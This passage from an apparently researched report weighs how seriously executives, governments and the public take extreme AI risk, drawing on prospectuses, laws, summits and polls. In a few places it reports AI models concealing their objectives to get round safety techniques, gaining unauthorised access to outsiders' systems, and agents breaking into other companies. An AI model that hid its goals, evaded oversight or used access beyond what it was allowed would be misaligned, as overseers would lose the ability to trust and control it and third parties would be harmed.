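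Lobbying is also hard to interpret. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, saying that such rules should come from the federal government. Altman had signed the sentence about extinction the year before, so OpenAI's opposition is evidence against reading his signature as support for any particular law. It is also evidence against the idea that the companies want safety rules to shut out competitors, because the bill would have mainly burdened the largest developers.

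Thomas wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do so once Anthropic's shares were worth billions. This applies the fourth test to one person, whose sacrifice is so far hypothetical.

### The warning to investors

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a prospectus describing its business and the risks to it. In its prospectus, which became public on 26 October 2026, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern.

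The law gives companies a strong incentive to include such warnings. Buyers can sue if a prospectus contains a false statement or leaves out something important, so disclosing a risk makes it harder to use against the company later. An extra paragraph costs almost nothing, so lawyers list remote dangers along with likely ones. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. Readers can therefore infer little from the phrase "existential risks" about how probable Anthropic's managers consider them.

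Legal caution doesn't explain everything, because other companies face the same law. SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted about 38 of 277 pages to risks when it listed in June, while Anthropic's draft devoted about 80 of 261. Few companies, if any, have told investors that their product could lead to human extinction.

The length of the risk section is weaker evidence than many headlines implied. According to Mills, Anthropic's list of risks runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But hardly anyone fears that quantum computers will end civilisation, and the list from Quantinuum, which makes them, runs to 50,400 words.

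Anthropic's specific admissions to investors deserve more attention than the famous phrase, because they are claims about the present and the company could be sued if they were false. It said that its models are getting better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions. It warned that a flawed model could undermine the company's safety research, because models do a growing share of that work. It also disclosed that four models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during tests, though it found no evidence that they were pursuing goals of their own.

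Anthropic's warning of existential risks did not deter investors. The company raised $81.3 billion and began trading on 19 November, and its shares closed 17% above the offer price that day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The share price doesn't show how likely investors think extinction is. If AI kills everyone, an investor who bought government bonds instead is no better off, so even a frightened buyer has no financial reason to pay less for the shares.

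### Executives in other industries

The best-known evidence about other executives is a June 2023 Yale poll in which 42% of the chief executives surveyed said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. Brown Political Review's *High Tech, High Minded* cites the poll to show that the worry extends beyond effective altruists.

Only 119 chief executives answered, so the 42% represents about 50 people. They passed only the first of the four tests, by calling extinction possible, and most respondents did not pass even that one. The poll took place weeks after the statement on extinction, when the subject was getting heavy news coverage, and it can't show what executives think after the incidents of 2026.

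Insurers have a more practical reason to form a view on AI risk, since they pay for losses. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. This is Anthropic's assessment, not the insurers', and it concerns the size of a possible loss, not its probability. An incident far short of extinction could also be uninsurable, and an attack of the kind Amodei describes, with hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, might be large enough.

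Some investors' advisers are also concerned about nearer-term problems. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question was what "model misbehavior" meant for Anthropic's ability to grow. A bank or hospital that wants to use AI agents needs to know whether they will stay within their instructions, and its managers can insist on that without having a view on whether AI could end the world.

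## What have governments accepted, and what have they done?

Governments can force companies to reduce a risk, which researchers and worried executives cannot do. Their responses to extreme AI risk fall into four levels, each more costly than the last:

1. naming the risk in an official text
2. paying for an institute to study it
3. binding developers by law
4. restricting development

The table shows the highest level each government had reached by December 2026. It counts only measures in force that deal at least partly with catastrophic risk, so it excludes bills, promises, and laws on deepfakes or hiring software.

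| Government | Level | Main measure | Still pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 3 | AI Act duties for models with "systemic risk" | Record of enforcement |
| California | 3 | Published safety plans and incident reports | |
| New York | 1 | Similar law, signed but not yet in force | Level 3 on 1 January 2027 |
| United States (federal) | 2 | Federal testing centre, plus a voluntary accord | Bill to ban superintelligence |
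| United Kingdom | 2 | AI Security Institute | Bill promised in 2024 |
| China | 2 | State-backed network of safety institutes | Dialogue with the United States |

### The summit texts

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration with the European Union at the first AI Safety Summit, in England. The signatories recognised the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and listed unintended problems of control as one possible source.

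By signing the declaration, these governments passed the first of the four tests, accepting that the risk is real. But the word "potential" doesn't imply any particular probability, and the declaration does not mention extinction or impose any duties. It mentions cybersecurity and biotechnology, so a minister worried only about hackers and engineered viruses could sign it sincerely.

The language became more specific in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised to define what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. In a separate statement, 27 countries and the European Union described severe risks, including models evading human oversight or copying themselves without permission. China attended but did not sign the statement. The companies' promises were voluntary, and such promises do little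 to bind anyone, as Anthropic showed when it later dropped its pledge to pause.

The organisers of the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, dropped "safety" from its name and called it the AI Action Summit. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that did not repeat the warning of catastrophic harm. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. US vice-president JD Vance told the summit that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The British government complained that the text did too little to address national security and global governance.

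The United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit, held in Delhi in February 2026, which concentrated on spreading AI's benefits and widening access to it. The United States and the United Kingdom, which had both refused to sign in Paris, had also renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025. The British institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

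The language on extreme risk in joint texts grew stronger until Seoul and then weakened for nearly two years. In autumn 2026 it grew stronger again, but in speeches by individual leaders. On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, and Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that technology executives were urging the UN to act. They gave their own views, which did not commit the council's 15 members to anything. Any of the five permanent members, including the United States, could veto binding rules. In November President Trump said his country opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

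### The White House accord

In September, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, though it includes measures against national security risks.

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice-president praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

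On 3 December officials met representatives of the signatories, which are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the milestones:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety.
- By the same day, it is to announce how it will check that its models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways.
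- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will "aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance.

These dates make the accord more than a statement of intent, because outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor. But the companies choose and pay their auditors, and no law penalises a company that misses a date. None of the milestones limits how fast a company may improve its models, which was the point of Amodei's essay. They also address the summer's break-ins more than the risk of human extinction. An official who thinks warnings of extinction are absurd could still want to stop AI agents from hacking other companies.

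The accord's title refers to "Super Intelligence", but Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. The title is therefore not evidence that the White House accepts those warnings either.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day. It is the clearest level 4 proposal before a major legislature. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has written safety rules.

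According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the House bill generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one. The EU presumes that models above the same threshold carry systemic risk, so their developers must test and report in Europe, but would have to stop work under Sanders's bill.

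Under the bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and companies could face forced dissolution, a "corporate death penalty", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). MeriTalk also quotes a summary that defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. That is a low threshold for a permanent ban, and a prosecutor could argue that some current models already meet it.

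Some AI company employees support the bill, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The article also said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Congress that had failed to agree on much milder rules.

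Those odds improved a little on 3 November, when Democrats won both chambers. The next day Ansari, who helped introduce the House bill, said a pause and a ban should top the party's agenda. But both bills were still in committee in November, and they will lapse if they don't pass before the new Congress meets in January. If the sponsors reintroduce them and Congress passes one, Trump can veto it, and overriding him takes two thirds of each chamber.

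The election also wasn't a vote on superintelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that where AI data centres were on the ballot, most voters opposed them, but largely because of electricity bills, noise and other local effects.

### The states and the European Union

California has gone further than the federal government. Since January 2026, its law SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, and it lists a model evading its developer's control as one possible cause. New York's RAISE Act, which takes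 effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties.

State law now covers loss of control, but a company can comply by publishing a plan and following it, even if the plan is poor. The largest fine in California is $1 million per violation, which would matter little to a company the size of Anthropic.

The European Union has the strongest binding rules. Its AI Act defines systemic risk to include large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society as a whole. Developers of models that pose this risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. An official code of practice, which companies may follow to show that they comply, lists loss of control among the risks to assess.

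These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which is the closest any government in the table comes to level 4. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission has had little time to show how strictly it will enforce the duties.

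European legislators had many reasons for passing the AI Act, and most of its text concerns ordinary products and present harms. The Act is better evidence that they consider large-scale risks worth regulating than that they expect an AI takeover.

### Britain's missing bill

Britain has a wider gap than any other major government between what it says about AI risk and what it has put into law. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords complained that the government had "stalled" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

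In July Andy Burnham became prime minister and gave his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, the right to attend cabinet. In October Narayan gave a speech on AI and security, and *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) asked whether his pledges went far enough. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling at the time to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

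Parliament has since put more pressure on the government. On 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session and a regulator with level 4 powers that could pause risky training and block the release of a model. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* notes that the AI Security Institute currently depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, so a developer can legally refuse to let it test a model.

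On 30 November Burnham told MPs that the world was approaching a "tipping point", at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He wants countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts the G20, a group of major economies, in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
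- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

This language on loss of control is stronger than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, and it came from a leader who had shown little interest in AI when he took office. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) collects commentary that attributes the change to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, but was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). Burnham evidently decided that the risk deserved priority without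 waiting for a confident forecast.

But he didn't announce a bill on frontier AI. Two days later Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law. There is a reasonable case for that order. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer, says Britain depends entirely on American and Chinese models, and a British law could do little about what happens in a San Francisco laboratory. However, international agreement is slow to reach when the American president opposes global rules, and waiting for Manchester would leave Britain's regulator without powers for at least another year. The MPs' report also recommends an international convention, but alongside a British law.

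Burnham committed another £500 million in the latest budget, though that sum covers AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as testing frontier AI.

### China and the dialogue with Washington

Chinese law requires companies to submit many public chatbots for a security assessment before launch, but the assessments deal mainly with political content, privacy and discrimination. Official guidance on AI safety discusses loss of human control, but it is not law. China is therefore at level 2 in the table, even though it regulates chatbots more strictly than the United States does.

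The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI and to create a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the nearly identical accounts that the two governments then published. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", but both said the purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits.

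In November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping urged Trump to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. China's account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

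Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. So Washington is restricting AI development in China, but to stay ahead rather than to make AI safer.

Each government's stance on AI safety suits its place in the AI race. Trump says the United States leads and that he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve that lead. China is short of the best chips and would gain if both sides showed restraint. Xi may be sincere, but his speeches would probably sound much the same if he cared only about catching up. A better test would be whether China accepts limits on its own developers to reduce extreme risk, which it has not yet done.

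An incident channel is useful even if the two governments disagree about extinction risk. If an AI agent from one country attacked a power grid in the other, both would want to establish quickly that it was not an act of war.

### Counting lawmakers

The best-known count of individual politicians' views, as distinct from official policy, comes from ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent superintelligence. By 5 May 2026, 125 British parliamentarians had signed its statement, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. These figures appear in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), an assessment by lgonza and a co-author, who both belong to a group that works with ControlAI and declare a conflict of interest.

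The 93 are about 6% of the roughly 1,450 members of the two houses at Westminster. They come from several parties and include a former AI minister, Viscount Camrose. About half of the politicians who met ControlAI's staff before taking a position went on to sign. That is impressive for a small campaign, but politicians who agree to meet are probably more open to the message than those who don't.

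The assessment describes the statement as recognising extinction risk, but the statement's first sentence reports only that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives have called for reducing that risk to be a global priority. The signatories' own claim, in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, is that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They then ask the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful models, which is a level 3 request, not a call for a ban.

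Some MPs want stronger measures. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, introduced a bill the group had drafted to prevent the development of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law. In March, Sobel and 11 co-sponsors also proposed amending a government cybersecurity bill to let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The amendment Burnham promised to the same bill in November was much milder, a review of whether government services should come under its rules.

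By comparison, 412 MPs, or 64% of the House of Commons, signed a motion for a climate law as part of a Friends of the Earth campaign that began in 2005, and Parliament passed the law three and a half years later. Signing a motion is easier than backing ControlAI's statement, and concern about climate was already widespread, but ControlAI is still far from that level of support. It also faces strong competition for politicians' attention. The assessment counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and others who favour the technology between late 2024 and late 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI.

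Counts from other countries are even weaker evidence of agreement. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) states that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March. Those are counts of meetings, and a lawmaker can attend a briefing and reject all of it.

Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local policymakers in the United States in 2022 and 2023 and found that most supported government oversight of AI. But the harms these officials expected included surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, which are similar to the harms AI researchers name when asked what worries them most. The survey is also too old to show what officials think after the incidents of 2026.

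### Do governments agree, or are the texts just cheap?

If governments sign these texts only because the texts require little of them, they should be more reluctant to accept binding duties. Much of the record fits this. Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which imposes no duties, but only the European Union and a few other governments have passed laws that bind frontier developers on catastrophic risk. Britain's government uses the most alarmed language but still has no bill.

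The Paris summit's statement also imposed no duties, yet two governments refused to sign it, and Britain objected partly because it found the text too weak on security. Governments evidently care what these statements contain, so their signatures are some evidence of their views. California's law is even harder to dismiss as an empty gesture, because the state is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and had more to lose than almost anywhere else if regulation drove AI companies away.

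A government can also believe in the risk and still refuse to act. A president might think that loss of control is a real danger, but that an American slowdown would only give China the lead. He would pass the first test but fail the fourth. Trump publicly makes this argument about China, though he has shown little sign of fearing loss of control.

Existing laws require companies to test their models, publish plans and report accidents. A legislator could support all of that while putting the chance of catastrophe at 1%, just as legislators require fire exits in buildings that will probably never burn. A pause would mean giving up far more, so its supporters would need to think the danger was greater or much closer. Sanders, Casar and Ansari support a pause, but no government in the table does.

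## What does the public believe, and how much does it matter to them?

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, and most tell pollsters that they worry about what AI could do to humanity. These answers don't show how often they think about the risks unprompted.

Several polls on AI came out in September 2026, in the weeks after Coxon's resignation. The first was Politico's, conducted by the London firm Public First and reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Reuters and Ipsos followed with a poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and CBS News with its own, reported in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared on 30 September. Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*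 (2026) describes another survey, from the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, which reached the press in October.

| Poll | Dates (2026) | Sample | Question, as reported | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Politico/Public First | same | same | Is AI "good enough", so that development should pause to reduce risks, or should it continue because of the benefits? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
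| CBS News/YouGov | published 18 September | US adults | What should happen to AI development? | Slow it down, but don't stop it |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 adults | Would slowing down AI development be a good or a bad thing? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |
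| Quinnipiac | same | same | Which of four options is closest to what US AI companies should do? | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Bryson Gillette | late September | 1,000 registered voters | Do you support or oppose companies building superintelligent AI? | 58% oppose |

### How the wording changes the answer

In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% said they were "concerned", and in Politico's, 63% saw "at least a moderate risk". SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an earlier YouGov poll for Yahoo News, conducted in October 2025, in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity.

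"Concerned", "moderate risk" and "likely" express different levels of belief. A parent can be somewhat concerned about a crash on the school run and still think one very unlikely. Quinnipiac's question was also about what AI "could potentially" do, which is hard to rule out. "Moderate risk" implies a stronger belief, but nobody defined it, so one person might take it to mean 2% and another 40%. "Likely" usually means more likely than not.

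Taken literally, the survey answers mean that most Americans in October 2025 put the chance that AI would destroy humanity above 50%. The median AI researcher in ESPAI's latest round put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10%. It is hard to believe that the public meant this literally. The question had no deadline, and "destroy humanity" can describe outcomes short of extinction, such as a world in which nobody thinks for themselves. Members of the public on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also expected AI to improve more slowly than the experts did, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that AI will probably destroy humanity.

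The polls agree more closely on the strongest answers. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were "very" concerned, and in Politico's, 37% called the risk significant or almost certain. The match is partly luck, because one question measures a feeling and the other a judgement about risk. Still, about four in ten is a safer estimate of how many Americans worry seriously about AI risk than either headline figure.

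Answers to policy questions also depend on the options offered. In a Politico poll that offered a pause or continued development, 48% chose the pause. In a Quinnipiac poll that also offered slowing down, 30% chose to stop. Some of Politico's 48% presumably wanted something milder than a halt and chose the closest option.

Two poll results are weak evidence for the fourth test, what people would give up, because slower AI is a sacrifice only for people who want AI. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Reuters and Ipsos found that 73% thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% put the lead first. Quinnipiac also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, so many supporters of a slowdown would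 not be giving up something they want.

### Agreeing with the question

People also tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. In the 1970s the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser put opposite statements about crime to two random groups of Americans. About 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions, and about 57% of the other group agreed with the reverse. The two figures add to 117%, so at least one person in six would have agreed with whichever statement they heard.

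None of the September questions simply asked people to agree with a statement, and Politico's question about a pause gave a reason for each side. "How concerned are you?" is more prone to acquiescence, the tendency to agree, because it implies that concern is the normal reply and asks only how much. Acquiescence probably inflates the 73% somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 55% to 13% on a question that offered "good" and "bad" equally.

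### Polls paid for by campaigners

Groups that campaign on AI also commission polls, often from reputable firms and with properly drawn samples. The Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 US adults in October 2025, when it released its statement against superintelligence. In that poll, 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast development with little regulation.

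The arithmetic in a poll like this is usually sound, but the group paying for the poll helps write the questions and decides which answers to publicise. "Until it is proven safe" is an easy condition to accept, since few people would want a powerful machine that might be unsafe. The result also combines people who would ban superhuman AI permanently with people who would accept it if it passed a good set of tests.

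Other sponsors have interests too. Bryson Gillette sells communications advice, so it has some reason to show companies that the public distrusts them. Its survey defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion, and 61% of voters said people would keep little or no control over it. The definition itself encourages that answer. News organisations like striking numbers, but Reuters, CBS and Quinnipiac have no campaign to promote, and their results point the same way as the campaigners' polls, so the majority in favour of caution doesn't depend on who paid for the poll.

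### Has concern risen?

Answers to questions repeated in the same words, the only kind that can measure a trend, moved little. SmarterArticles writes that September "did move the numbers" and cites the Politico poll, but Politico's 63% can't show a rise from YouGov's 53% because the two polls differ in pollster, question and possible answers.

- Reuters and Ipsos found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society in September, up from 36% in August and the highest share since they first asked in March. Each poll of this size has a margin of error of about three points, so the margin for the difference between two of them is about four, and the rise could be chance.
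- Quinnipiac reported that the share expecting more harm than good in daily life had changed little since its poll of March 2026, before the summer's incidents.
- Pew Research Center, a non-partisan institute in Washington, has asked for years whether people are more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI. The concerned share was 37% in 2021 and 52% by the middle of 2026.

Nearly the whole increase in the Pew figure came in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The figure had reached 52% by August 2023 and then stayed within a few points of that for three years, although SmarterArticles describes the rise as steady.

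All three series are about AI in general, so they may have missed a change in views about extinction. Someone who already disliked AI can become more frightened of it without changing any of these answers. Still, it is fairly clear that by October 2025, nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a majority was willing to call the destruction of humanity likely.

### How high it ranks

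AI ranks much lower when people have to compare it with other problems. In May 2026 Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in contested districts to pick the one issue that Congress should make its top priority, and 1% chose AI. The survey came before the summer's incidents. Allowing only one choice also understates concern about everything except the leading issues, since housing got 1% too and plenty of Americans worry about rent.

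More people name AI when a survey lets them choose several issues. An AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults on 8–12 October found that 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The share was 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran. The figure for AI is high for an issue that hardly featured in earlier elections, but it includes people who care about AI for any reason, including jobs, deepfakes and electricity bills.

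Open-ended questions are the strictest test of salience. Every month, Gallup asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, and in 2025 hardly anyone named AI or technology. Those answers are too old to show whether that changed after September 2026.

SmarterArticles cites a different Gallup result as evidence that AI is nowhere near the top of people's worries. In March 2026, Gallup asked Americans how much they worried about 16 domestic problems, and 61% worried a great deal about health care. But AI was not on the list, so the poll is weak evidence of how much Americans worry about it.

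The *Survey of American Fears*, an annual study by Chapman University in California, included questions specifically about AI for the first time in April 2026, and two of its AI fears entered the top ten, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. Of 1,221 adults, 51.9% were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm politics, which ranked third behind corrupt officials (61.1%) and the United States joining a new world war (58%). Fear that AI would harm the economy ranked seventh, at 49.7%. Their entry into the top ten reflects the new questions rather than a sudden change of mood, and neither fear is about extinction.

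Behaviour is another way to measure priority. SmarterArticles points out that about 300 people marched through London in February 2026 in what the organisers called the largest protest ever held about AI safety. It argues that people who seriously expected to die because of AI would do more. The argument has some merit, but the march took place months before the September warnings and in a different country from the polls the article compares it with. People may also feel, as they do about nuclear war, that marching would change nothing.

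### What the midterm voters said

In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), a national survey of voters in the 3 November elections, about four in ten called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. That leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues combined.

Exit polls did ask about the data centres that run AI. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, quotes an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. About three quarters would oppose one in their own community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most crucial issue.

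The most common objections to data centres were about local effects, as they were in the local ballots. In August, survey researchers asked 1,000 adults to explain in their own words why they opposed data centres. According to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 28% raised the environment, 15% noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10% utility bills. Another 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and the industry. This category is broader than fear of extinction, and the respondent quoted as an example wanted AI to be better regulated and "proven safe" before anyone deployed it on a massive scale.

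Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that would have good reason to present the result as support for its cause. He told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represented voters' fear of losing their jobs and livelihoods to AI, along with rising energy prices and the corruption of "Big Tech oligarchs", but he didn't mention extinction.

Opposition to data centres is still connected to attitudes to AI. CBS News found that most voters think AI does more harm than good, and that this group opposed a local data centre, while voters who expect AI to help society were more open to one. Voters can also act against a data centre through their county, which can refuse a building permit but has no way to block superintelligence.

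Voters who did care about extreme AI risk had trouble finding a party to vote for. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) reports that 51% of 3,554 adults surveyed in July agreed with neither party on AI policy. An issue rarely decides votes while the parties look the same on it. Republican and Democratic voters weren't far apart on the risk either. In September, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% of both groups thought it almost certain. They differed more on what to do, with 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters favouring a pause. Another 40% of Trump voters wanted development to continue.

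### Misuse, jobs and machines that act alone

When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. In surveys, AI researchers are also much more concerned about misuse than about machines escaping control.

The 52% probably includes both people who fear engineered viruses and people thinking of scam calls. Even so, a third of the country chose autonomous agents over human misuse, which is a high figure for a danger that until recently appeared mainly in films. CBS News found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

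The public is much more worried about AI's effect on jobs than experts are. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts in the second half of 2024. It drew the experts from authors and presenters at recent AI conferences.

| Pew's comparison | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
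| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| More worried that government regulation will not go far enough than that it will go too far | 58% | 56% |

The public was far more pessimistic than the experts about AI's overall effects, but the two groups had similar concerns about false information and weak regulation. Pew didn't ask either group how likely extinction was, so its comparison doesn't show which group fears it more. The comparison does count against the idea that ordinary people simply picked up their pessimism from AI experts, because the experts as a whole weren't pessimistic.

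Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, but many think their warnings are sincere. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in these leaders. In Politico's poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics such as Stilgoe fear that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total and registered their plans in advance, so they couldn't choose a convenient analysis after seeing the results.

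Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about its immediate effects on society, such as bias, and others read about its benefits. They then reported how much various dangers worried them. If people had only a fixed amount of worry, those who read about catastrophe should have worried less about bias or misinformation than the other participants did.

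Headlines about AI catastrophe increased participants' concern about catastrophic risks but did not change their concern about immediate harms. In general, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential risks.

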